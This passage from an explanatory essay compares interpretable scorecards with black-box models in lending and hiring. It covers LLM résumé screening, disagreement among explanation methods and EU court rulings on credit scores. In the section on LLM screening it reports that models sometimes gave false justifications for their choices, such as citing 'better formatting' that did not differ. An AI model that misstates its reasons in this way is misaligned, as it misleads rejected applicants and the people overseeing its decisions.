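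The last column matters more to applicants. With one extra point of AUC, the lender could make about 245 more loans per 10,000 applicants without raising its default rate, and about 230 of those borrowers would repay. A loss of accuracy that a bank could easily absorb may still mean refusals for a few hundred people who deserved credit. Anyone applying Rudin's rule, which allows a black box only where it predicts better, would have to decide whether lending to those 230 people is enough to justify one.

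Published estimates often measure something other than a bank's yearly gain. Schwartz and colleagues cite a possible 12.4% to 17% cut in regulatory capital, the money a bank's owners must have at stake in case loans go bad. If the bank in the example needs $5 million of capital, the cut would free $620,000 to $850,000, but the bank would save only the yearly cost of that money. At 10%, the saving is $62,000 to $85,000 a year, about as much as one AUC point brings in.

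A higher AUC is also worth nothing to a lender if the ranking improves only among the riskiest 3,000 applicants, because the lender still makes the same 7,000 loans. A model can also rank people well but get the overall level of risk wrong. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender that priced 7,000 loans on estimates that were 1.4 points too low would face about 100 more defaults than it had budgeted for, at a cost of $500,000. The lender can correct the error by rescaling the estimates, but it has to check them first to find it.

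### Who gets the opaque part of a hybrid

A hybrid model that keeps a scorecard inside matches XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, but the scorecard dominates few of its decisions. By the study's own measure, only 6.3% of the Taiwanese customers got a fully interpretable prediction, and machine learning drove the predictions for 65.1%.

In the East African data, which cover Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, the hybrid used opaque predictions more for some people than for others. It put 66% of rural people in the group driven by machine learning, compared with 48% of urban people. The share was 68% for people with primary education or less and 36% for those with more schooling. It was 22 percentage points higher for Ugandans than for Kenyans, and almost equal for men and women. A lender using such a system would find it hardest to give reasons to the people with the least access to banks.

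The study's interpretability ratio may explain part of this pattern because, as the researchers acknowledge, it favours high estimates. Rural and less educated people have fewer accounts, so their predictions tend to count as opaque even when the correction is no larger. Counting how often the correction reverses the scorecard's decision in each group would be more informative.

The study also predicts who owns a bank account, not who repays a loan. The researchers chose this data because they knew of no public African data on defaults that recorded sex, education and location as fully. But a farmer may have no account because the nearest branch is a day's journey away, which is weak evidence of whether she would repay. The study shows how to check who gets the opaque predictions, but the size of the gaps may be quite different for real loans.

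The researchers used SHAP to examine the boosted trees, the opaque part of the model. The trees mostly reweighted facts that the scorecard already had, such as phone access, age and country, and had picked up no hidden signal. For example, the scorecard raised every Kenyan's estimate because many people in Kenya have accounts. This made the estimates too high for many rural or less educated Kenyans, and the trees lowered them. An analyst could add that correction to the scorecard as a small table of country and education, then test whether the trees still improve the predictions.

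## Whether the trade-off is the same in hiring

A lender can compare a scorecard with a black box by waiting a year or two and counting the defaults, but an employer has no equally definite outcome to count. An employer could judge a warehouse stock planner by how often the shelves run empty, how long she stays or what her supervisor thinks of her, and each measure might favour a different candidate. Until the employer picks one, nobody can say whether an inspectable model would choose worse planners than a black box.

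### What employers can measure

Researchers mostly measure job performance by supervisors' overall ratings, which are noisy. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an average reliability of 0.61 for ordinary jobs and 0.46 for managers, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error. It adds that researchers often don't say what the raters were judging, which might be the work alone or also helpfulness to colleagues. Supervisors can also be biased. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) mentions research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential.

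Like lenders, employers never learn how the people they turn away would have done. The large American firm that Li and colleagues studied turned down 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and hired 0.6%. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, only 296 had performance ratings. A lender that approves most applicants is missing outcomes for a much smaller share of them.

### How well selection methods predict

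Personnel psychologists measure accuracy with a validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores on a selection method and their later performance:

r = average of (z for score × z for performance)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which a person is above or below average. A coefficient r of 0 means that the scores do not predict performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two random candidates has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/180° of being the better worker, which can be read much like an AUC.

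Hiring can make a selection method look less useful than it is. If an employer takes only people who scored above 80 on a test, its staff all have similar scores, so the scores explain little about who does better. Researchers therefore adjust coefficients upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much. Those reviews calculated the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. But in about 80% of the studies, the people tested were existing staff. Employers had usually chosen them by other means, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would.

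| Method | Estimate from 1998 | Estimate from 2022 | Pairs ranked correctly (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

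The figure for ability tests has since fallen again, to 0.23 (0.16 before any adjustment) in a review of 113 studies from this century. Some psychologists think the new estimates are too low, because scores can be unusually similar among existing staff as well. Sackett and colleagues accept that this happens but consider it rare.

An employer can't assume that it will get the average result. The middle 80% of validities for structured interviews run from 0.18 to 0.66. A firm needs many hires to check how well a method works for its own jobs. If it finds a correlation of 0.30 among 100 employees, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47, so the method could be as weak as an unstructured interview or as good as a structured one.

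Combining hiring methods predicts job performance better than using the best one alone. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a weighted sum of six common methods would have a correlation of 0.61 with job performance, enough to rank 71% of pairs of candidates correctly. The structured interview has the largest weight, 0.39, and the ability test has 0.23. A candidate could check the sum by hand, but she would be puzzled to lose points for doing well on the test of how she would handle situations at work. That test has a weight of −0.13 because it overlaps with the other methods.

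### Whether complex formulas predict better

Even a simple formula usually combines such information better than a person does. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found that predictions were consistently and substantially less valid when people combined the data by judgement, even when those people were experts who knew the job and the organisation. Researchers in the field have asked more recently whether complex formulas predict better than simple ones. Putka, Beatty and Reeder (2018), in *Modern Prediction Methods*, suggested that techniques from computer science might be useful to researchers who study organisations.

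The strongest result for complex models comes from Mexico. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) uses data from a platform that screens applicants for warehouse, driving and shop jobs. Applicants answer 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot, such as whether they stay calm when a colleague treats them badly. The models predict who will still be in the job after 90 days. At a consumer goods firm, a coffee chain and a clothing retailer, logistic regression had AUCs of 0.56, 0.53 and 0.58, little better than guessing. A random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees grown on different samples of the data, reached 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92.

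If these figures hold up, an employer that insisted on logistic regression would lose most of the questionnaire's predictive value, a far bigger loss than any in the credit studies. But the researchers didn't try a binned scorecard or an explainable boosting machine, so a readable model that can fit curves might recover some of it. The forests' accuracy is also surprisingly high for a self-report questionnaire. The researchers tested each forest on applications it had not seen, but they split the data by application, not by person or hiring date. If some workers' answers appear more than once, a forest can gain accuracy by matching the copies, which a logistic regression can't do. A test on people hired later would rule this out.

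Each firm's forest was also accurate only for that firm's own workers. When Alidaee and colleagues applied each forest to the other firms' workers, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.51. A vendor therefore can't use its accuracy at one client to justify an opaque model at another. The effect of a trait can also differ between firms. Higher scores for emotional control generally went with a lower predicted chance of staying at the coffee chain, but a higher one at the clothing retailer. An applicant who learned only that the coffee chain had rejected her because of "emotional control" would probably assume that she had too little, even though the chain's model generally favored lower scores.

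Forests trained for the same employer also ranked applicants differently. The researchers divided each firm's workers into two halves and trained a forest on each. The two forests were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85 depending on the firm, but their rankings of new applicants had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.45. An applicant near the top of one list could be far down the other, and the employer would have no reason to prefer either list based on accuracy.

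### What a better algorithm gained

Li and colleagues compared recruiters with two algorithms on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Both algorithms use logistic regression to estimate the chance that an applicant would get the job if the firm interviewed her. The standard one picks the people with the highest estimates. The exploring one adds a bonus for uncertainty:

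score = estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 10%. The firm has seen many people like the first, so her uncertainty is 1 percentage point. The second has an unusual background, so her uncertainty is 4 points. Their scores are about 12 and 18, so the second gets the interview, and the firm learns something about people like her.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who get the job | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
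|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% |

The algorithms picked many people whom the firm never interviewed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have done from similar people it did interview. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain profile, each of those interviewed counted for ten. The estimates are misleading if recruiters notice something in a résumé that the data leave out. To check, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, since the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose were no more likely to get the job than those whom lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that recruiters had no such insight.

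However, the firm itself decides who gets the job, so the algorithms would learn any prejudice its interviewers had. The performance data cover only about 200 of the people it hired. Among them, the candidates recruiters would have favoured got fewer top ratings. Those the two algorithms favoured got slightly more, but that could be due to chance.

Both algorithms are logistic regressions, so the firm could roughly triple its hires per interview without using an unreadable model. Li and colleagues did not test whether a black box would do even better. The exploring algorithm is harder to explain to candidates, even though its formula is short. In an honest letter to the first applicant in the example, the firm would have to tell her that it already knew enough about people like her.

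### How a language model scores a résumé

The newest black box in hiring is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The employer's software combines the job description, the résumé and an instruction into one text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one instruction is to rate how well the résumé fits the job with a single score from 1 to 10. The model calculates how likely each possible continuation of the text is and produces one, such as "7". That number depends on billions of weights, which the developers set by training the model on text of all kinds, not on records of how well stock planners did their jobs.

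Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested language models as résumé screeners without using data on job performance. They had language models write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications in each of 186 job descriptions. They then removed up to three required qualifications, or added up to three preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was better by design. Nine models had to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

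The models picked the better résumé in 44% to 93% of pairs when the two differed by one qualification, and in 73% to 99% when they differed by three. For eight of the nine models, most mistakes were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the task is easier than real hiring, where one candidate may have the degree and the other the experience.

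The researchers also reworded résumés without changing the qualifications, and added names or awards that suggested a candidate's race and sex. The models should have declined to choose between these equally qualified candidates, but most picked one in more than 10% of pairs. For software engineers, the rate ranged from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Awards and memberships that stated a candidate's race or sex generally caused more of these mistakes than names did. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Earlier research had found bias in the opposite direction, so an employer can't guess which groups its own model favors.

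### Reasons written after the score

A language model can justify its score, but the justification may not describe what produced the score. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) prompts the model for a score out of 10, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. Language models generate text in order, so the model writes the justification after the score is set. The justification may still name the right factor, because the same résumé influenced both. If the prompt asked for the reason first, the reason could influence the score, but this wouldn't be guaranteed.

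Castleman and colleagues read some of the reasons their models gave and found that some were false. A model would sometimes describe two candidates as equally qualified, then choose one and cite "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. A rejected candidate who saw the reason but not the other résumé could not have known it was false.

An employer can test a stated reason by changing the résumé and running the model again. Suppose the model rated the applicant for warehouse planner a "low fit" and gave "no experience with stock-planning software" as the reason. If the employer adds that experience to the résumé and the rating is still "low fit", the reason was at best incomplete. If removing a gap between two jobs raises his score, the stated reason left out a factor that affected it.

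*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* applies the same idea on a larger scale. It uses invented freelancers with every combination of a set of characteristics, and estimates how much each characteristic adds to the score with a linear regression. An employer could compare these weights with the reasons the model usually gives. But the weights are averages, so they can't confirm why a particular person was rejected.

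### A rubric with fixed weights

An employer can also write a rubric instead of asking the language model for an overall judgement. For example, the rubric might give 4 points for experience with stock-planning software, 3 for scheduling deliveries and 2 for a forklift licence, with a pass mark of 6. The model only checks whether each item appears in the résumé and quotes the relevant line. Ordinary software adds up the points.

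Suppose the man gets 5 points and is rejected. His résumé gives the brand name of the planning program he used, which the model failed to recognise. If the employer shows him the rubric, he can see that he got none of the 4 points and can point to the line on his résumé that should have earned them, bringing his total to 9. An overall score of 5 out of 10 would not have shown him what the model missed.

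*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested language models with and without a rubric. Every model reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added to a résumé when it had a rubric. Without a rubric, the result depended on the form of the answer. When three qualifications changed, scores from 0 to 100 changed most and pass-or-fail verdicts least, so an employer that asks only for a verdict may miss real differences between candidates.

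Fixed weights make a rubric consistent but not necessarily accurate. Years of experience, for example, hardly predict who does the job well (their validity is 0.07), but an employer might still give them most of the points because they are easy to extract and sound relevant.

### Accuracy that nobody has measured

An employer can defend a black box as more accurate only if it has compared the system with a readable model, on an outcome that matters in its own workplace. Few employers seem able to do this, since *Decision Traces* (2026) observes that hiring platforms typically analyse résumés without connecting them to later performance. Published accuracy figures may also measure something other than performance. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), written by the developers of a hiring model called Match Score, reports that the model was more accurate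 than the general language models they tested and treated groups more evenly. According to Castleman and colleagues, accuracy in that study meant overlap with people whom employers had already hired. A model can do well on that measure by repeating recruiters' mistakes.

Vendors' best answer is that employers would otherwise usually rely on a hurried recruiter, not a carefully built scorecard. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Koenig et al., 2023), which the vendor HireVue hosts on its website, reports that software can score candidates' written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as human judges, and much more efficiently. Employers could then ask thousands of applicants structured questions, which they could not afford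 to do with human interviewers.

This is a good reason to replace hurried recruiters with software, but it doesn't show that the software has to be opaque, because logistic regressions also did better than recruiters at the firm Li and colleagues studied. The vendors' case is stronger for spoken answers, which no points table can score directly. Even there, the software could score each answer separately against a published standard and compute the total with a fixed formula.

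The three Mexican employers did much of what a fair comparison requires. Before using any scores, they hired as usual, gave the workers the questionnaire and recorded who was still there after 90 days. With such records, an employer could fit a scorecard and a random forest to the same workers and test both on the next year's hires. If the forest still led by 0.3, banning it would harm the employer and the applicants who would have stayed but were rejected by the scorecard. An employer that has not made this comparison has no known gain in accuracy to weigh against the harm to candidates whose rejection nobody can explain.

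## Whether generated reasons are true to the model

When a black-box model rejects an applicant, the deployer has to work out the reasons afterwards, and this can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a lender's letter gives "high card balances" as the main reason for a refusal. First, the letter misstates the model if the balances hardly affected the score. Second, the balances may have counted, but an equally sound calculation would have put a missed payment first. Third, the stated reason may be correct, but the applicant may wrongly conclude from it, for example, that paying down his cards would get him the loan. More exact arithmetic helps only with the first problem.

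### Reasons that misstate the model

Misstatements are a particular risk when the deployer explains an imitation of its system. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit tool that fits a weighted sum to hiring software's scores, then reports how many points each protected characteristic, or a stand-in for one, contributed to a candidate's score. The paper correctly calls these explanations faithful to the weighted sum "by construction", but the software that produced the score may work differently from the weighted sum.

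For example, suppose the software takes 10 points off for a career gap, but only from candidates over 50. If half the candidates are over 50 and gaps are equally common at all ages, the best-fitting sum takes 5 points off everybody with a gap. A 30-year-old would be told that his gap lowered his score by 5 points, when it had no effect.

A lender can also calculate the reason correctly and then describe it wrongly. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. A letter that gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects future income. The applicant might respond by sending payslips, even though the model did not use her pay.

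### Two correct answers from one scorecard

A lender may have to choose which reason to give even when its model is readable and its arithmetic is exact. The scorecard from earlier subtracts 60 points for high balances and 40 for a missed payment, adds 30 for a long history, and has a pass mark of 560. The man with high balances, a missed payment and a short history scores 500, and the lender has to decide which of these facts was the main reason he failed.

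Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official commentary on Regulation B describes methods for choosing reasons, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For each fact, the lender calculates how far the applicant's points fall below the group's average, and lists the largest shortfall first.

Suppose 70% of all applicants have high balances, 20% have a missed payment and 50% have a long history. The average applicant then loses 42 points for balances (0.7 × 60). The man loses 60, so his shortfall is 18 points.

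The people near the pass mark are different. Suppose three-quarters of them score 560 and have low balances, a missed payment and a short history. The other quarter score 570 and have high balances, no missed payment and a long history. So in this group, 25% have high balances, 75% have a missed payment and 25% have a long history.

| Fact | His points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
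|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High balances | −60 | −42 | 18 | −15 | 45 |
| Missed payment | −40 | −8 | 32 | −30 | 10 |
| Short history | 0 | +15 | 15 | +7.5 | 7.5 |

The missed payment ranks first when he is compared with all applicants, but his card balances rank first when the comparison is with people near the pass mark. Both calculations are correct. The missed payment makes his file unusual, since most applicants also have high balances. But paying down his cards would bring his score to 560 and get him a loan, whereas without the missed payment he would still score only 540.

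A letter with two reasons would name the same two facts either way, but in a different order. The choice matters more if the letter gives only one reason, or if the applicant acts only on the first. A lender with a scorecard this short could avoid the choice by sending him the whole points table, whereas disclosing a whole black-box model would be little use to him. If the lender sends only the principal reasons, they are as ambiguous as reasons from a complex model, even though its own model can be inspected.

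Explanations of hiring software also depend on whom a candidate is compared with. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* compares candidates with the group that the software favours, and calls this choice "deliberate and consequential". If software takes 10 points off everyone over 50, and half the candidates are over 50, an older candidate's age lowers her score by 10 points compared with a younger candidate but by only 5 compared with the average.

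### How often explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. On the plain scorecard, LIME would show the man losing 60, 40 and 30 points for his balances, missed payment and short history, because LIME fits a simple sum and the scorecard is a simple sum. SHAP would give 18, 32 and 15 if it compared each loss with the average across all applicants.

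Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and another had twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German data, perhaps because there were more facts to rank. They also disagreed about logistic regressions, though often less than about neural networks.

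The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting results. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

In a separate study, 25 academics and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose a version of SHAP 67% of the time and a method called Gradient × Input 7% of the time. In about a third of their justifications, they cited the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and in another third they said the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here, because a true explanation of a model that has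 learned something strange will also seem strange.

Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to do so, and only two tried to measure which explanation was closer to the model. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the reasons a deployer gives may depend on which method its analyst prefers.

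### Reasons that change when the lender retrains

A lender that retrains its model may get different reasons for the same applicant. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, in some cases, no ranking of a model's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose salary and bonus predict default about equally well and tend to rise and fall together. Training the model twice, with different random numbers, may produce one model that relies more on salary and another that relies more on the bonus. A faithful ranking puts the input each model relies on more first, so it changes between the two models. Using the same order for both would make the ranking wrong for one of them, and calling the inputs a tie would leave it incomplete.

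The same argument applies to inspectable models, such as the interchangeable scorecards for a lender that gets each balance from two agencies.

To see how often this affects refusals, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight facts each. Five of the facts were strongly correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 boosted models on the data. For 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model supplied it.

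That figure probably overstates the problem for real letters. It seems to count every applicant on whom the 25 models were not unanimous, so any two models would disagree less often. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, and a lender could reasonably describe either as "income". The researchers found no unstable pairs in real Lending Club data, because the correlated facts differed clearly in importance. But in the Taiwanese credit card data, some rankings of customers' monthly bills changed because the bills were so alike from month to month.

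Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used the same Taiwanese data to train 100 models that differed only in their random numbers. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. The most and least important facts kept their ranks from model to model, but those in the middle changed rank. Lin and Wang ranked facts by importance across all customers, so their results don't show how many individual letters would change. They suggest that the third or fourth reason in a letter is less dependable than the first.

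Reasons were much more stable in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. When they refitted their model with two other boosting programs but kept the same comparison group, the leading reason did not change for 94% to 97% of refused applicants. Much of the difference is probably because they put related facts into six groups before calculating the shares, whereas Caraker and colleagues treated each kind of income separately. Changing the comparison group had a much larger effect, as described earlier, so for a lender that wants consistent letters, the choice of comparison group matters more than the choice of boosting program.

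### When the lender chooses the reason

Ambiguity in an explanation does less harm when the person producing it wants to find the model's faults. An analyst checking her own employer's model can run three explanation methods and investigate anything odd, but a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant may prefer a reason that discourages further questions.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations fail when the two sides' interests are opposed in this way. Even when the algorithm is fully known, no single explanation is the correct one to hold the lender to. The lender can therefore look for reasons that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest, without tampering with any explanation method. Suppose an agency's mistake put a missed payment on the file of the man with 500 points. If the lender gives only one reason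 and uses the comparison with people near the pass mark, the letter will mention his balances, which he knows are high. The lender will have told him nothing false, but he will have less reason to check his file.

The paper also points out that an algorithm's information about the world is coarse and incomplete, which limits the reasons anyone can derive from the algorithm. If the man missed the payment because he was in hospital and the data don't record this, no method can take it into account.

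This argument is about what lenders can do, though they may rarely do it. Some deployers could go further, since Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that explanations of a biased model can be made to look innocent.

### Accurate reasons that mislead

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from card use alone. Its estimate is 12% for people who never use their cards, falls steadily to 4% for those who use 20% of their limit, and then rises again. The average estimate is 8%. A woman who uses 5% of her limit has an estimated risk of 10%, so SHAP correctly attributes +2 percentage points to her card use. If she takes this as advice to use her cards less and stops using them, her estimated risk rises to 12%.

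Her share also depends on people unlike her. If a new version of the model gave much higher risks to people who have used up their limits, the average might rise to 13%. Her share would then be −3 points, even though the model would treat her and everybody with similar card use as before.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use this dependence on distant cases to prove a general result. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap between a score and the average, and which treat facts separately whenever the model does. Someone who sees only a fact's share can't reliably tell whether increasing that fact would raise or lower the score. In the worst case:

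chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1. The proof requires models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as neural networks can, so it doesn't apply to linear models.

A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them about credit approval, and tried to use the shares to predict how a slight change to each input would affect the output. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not consistently. The researchers did not test boosted trees, the usual black box in lending, so SHAP may be more reliable there.

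Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation includes a reason that an applicant would almost certainly misread. One refused applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file made the second-largest contribution to the refusal when they compared the applicant with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed. They had built the simulation so that a long history raises the risk for people who use much of their card limit. A letter listing "length of credit history" would have been true to the model, but the applicant would have concluded that 24 years was too short. Real lending data may contain no such pattern, but a boosted model can learn one, and the stock phrase doesn't show whether a long or a short history counted against the applicant.

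### What better methods can cure

Calculating the shares exactly instead of estimating them can remove some misstatements. This is possible for tree models and for small numbers of grouped facts. A group's share isn't always the sum of its members' shares, so lenders need to form the groups before the calculation.

Even when the shares are exact, the lender can choose the comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov write, "Exact allocation does not choose the reference policy". If the lender committed to a comparison in advance, as suggested earlier, it would have less freedom, and if it published the method, outsiders could criticise the choice. The missed payment would still be as defensible a reason as the balances, but at least everybody would get reasons on the same basis.

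The lender should use a fixed rule to choose the comparison group, because a new model may accept different people. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced their boosting program with CatBoost and kept the approval rate the same, only 78% to 82% of the applicants in their comparison group, who had narrowly passed before, still passed.

Caraker and colleagues deal with retraining by averaging the shares from 25 models and reporting a tie when two facts are too close to separate. For each pair of facts, they calculate:

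Z = average difference in importance ÷ (standard deviation of the difference / √number of models)

If salary leads the bonus by 2 points on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 10, Z is 2 / (10/5), or 1. That is below their threshold of 1.96, so they would not rank one above the other. In their simulation of refusals, averaging made every applicant's top reason stable, and income facts were tied in 12.3% of cases.

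If only one of the 25 models refused the applicant, the averaged Shapley shares may misrepresent that model. The lender can solve this by also averaging the models' scores and basing the decision on that average. The Shapley shares of an average score equal the averages of the individual models' shares, as long as the reference stays the same, so the reasons would be true of the system that refused the applicant.

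*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would spare analysts some arbitrary choices. But two methods can agree and both mislead the applicant, so their agreement is weak evidence that a letter gives accurate reasons.

Lenders can also test reasons against the model, but the tests can conflict. The sufficiency test keeps only the facts listed in the letter and checks whether they are enough to produce the result. The comprehensiveness test removes those facts and checks how much the result changes. Both are easy to apply to the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, in which late payments add 3 to an applicant's log-odds of default and recent inquiries add 2.5. A short history combined with heavy card use adds 4, but neither adds anything alone.

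| Reasons in the letter | Log-odds added by these facts alone | Fall in log-odds without them |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and card use | 3 | 7 |

The letter about inquiries does better than the letter about card use on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks how well the shares predict changes in the score, can each contradict the others. They conclude that being true to the model is an incomplete requirement. Somebody still has to decide which comparisons matter, what counts as a good result and how to combine the results, and should justify those decisions by the explanation's purpose. If a letter is meant to help people find errors in their files, comprehensiveness seems the better test, because it measures how much a correction would change.

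The best protection against misleading reasons is to test directly how the model's output would change if the applicant's inputs changed. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running a model many times with altered inputs can reveal effects that shares do not show. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response to small changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender can also forbid curves like the one for card use by requiring that the estimated risk never fall as card use rises. Applicants would then know which way to change their card use without interpreting a share. The lender can also print beside each reason the score that the applicant would have without it.

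## What the law requires people to be told

When a refusal has several correct explanations, the law partly determines which ones the deployer must give. In the European Union, people can ask how an automated system reached its result. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons. American employers usually don't have to give rejected candidates any reasons, although a lawsuit in California could give candidates a right to see the scores that vendors produce about them.

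### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian woman, identified in the court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company turned her down because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her by computer and found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

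The agency had told CK very little. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

An invented example shows how little a person learns from that phrase. Suppose the agency awards up to 100 points each for age group, address and sex, and takes the average, and the phone company requires 55. A woman with 80, 20 and 50 points averages 50 and fails. With 40 points for her address, she would average 56.7 and pass. The agency could truthfully tell her that the three facts had equal weight, and she would not learn that she was refused the contract because of her address. Facts with equal weight can also differ in influence. If the points for sex range only from 45 to 55, sex can change the average by at most 3.3 points, while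 address can change it by 33.

The score CK received showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk even for €10 a month. The agency may have sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her.

In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined to do so. The city took the view that the agency had told CK enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to disclose at least:

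- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

In the invented example, the woman would learn from this that her address earned 20 points and which other addresses earn the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

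### When a score is itself a decision

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. The right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. This rule was hard to apply to credit scores, because the agency that calculates a score does not decide whether to offer a contract. The agency could reply that it had made no decision, while a phone company that used the score could truthfully say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

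The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA had told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but not which facts it had used or how much each counted. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, summarises the ruling as saying that when an agency automatically scores someone's ability to pay, the score is itself an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The agency must then explain the score.

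The woman with the leaking roof would benefit from this ruling, because her bank only compared the agency's score with a cut-off. It is less certain whether the man who applied to be a warehouse planner would benefit. In practice the software rejected him, because the recruiter read only the top five applications. But the ruling was about a credit agency, and a court would have to extend it to hiring software. If the recruiter had read all 200 applications and treated the ranking as one consideration among several, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions would probably not apply. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that before SCHUFA many lawyers thought the rule did not cover a decision if a human was in a position to check each case, even if that person tended to trust the machine.

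The Court of Justice had suspended CK's case until it decided the SCHUFA case. After that decision, the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions, because the SCHUFA ruling established who must explain a score but not what the explanation must contain.

### What counts as an explanation

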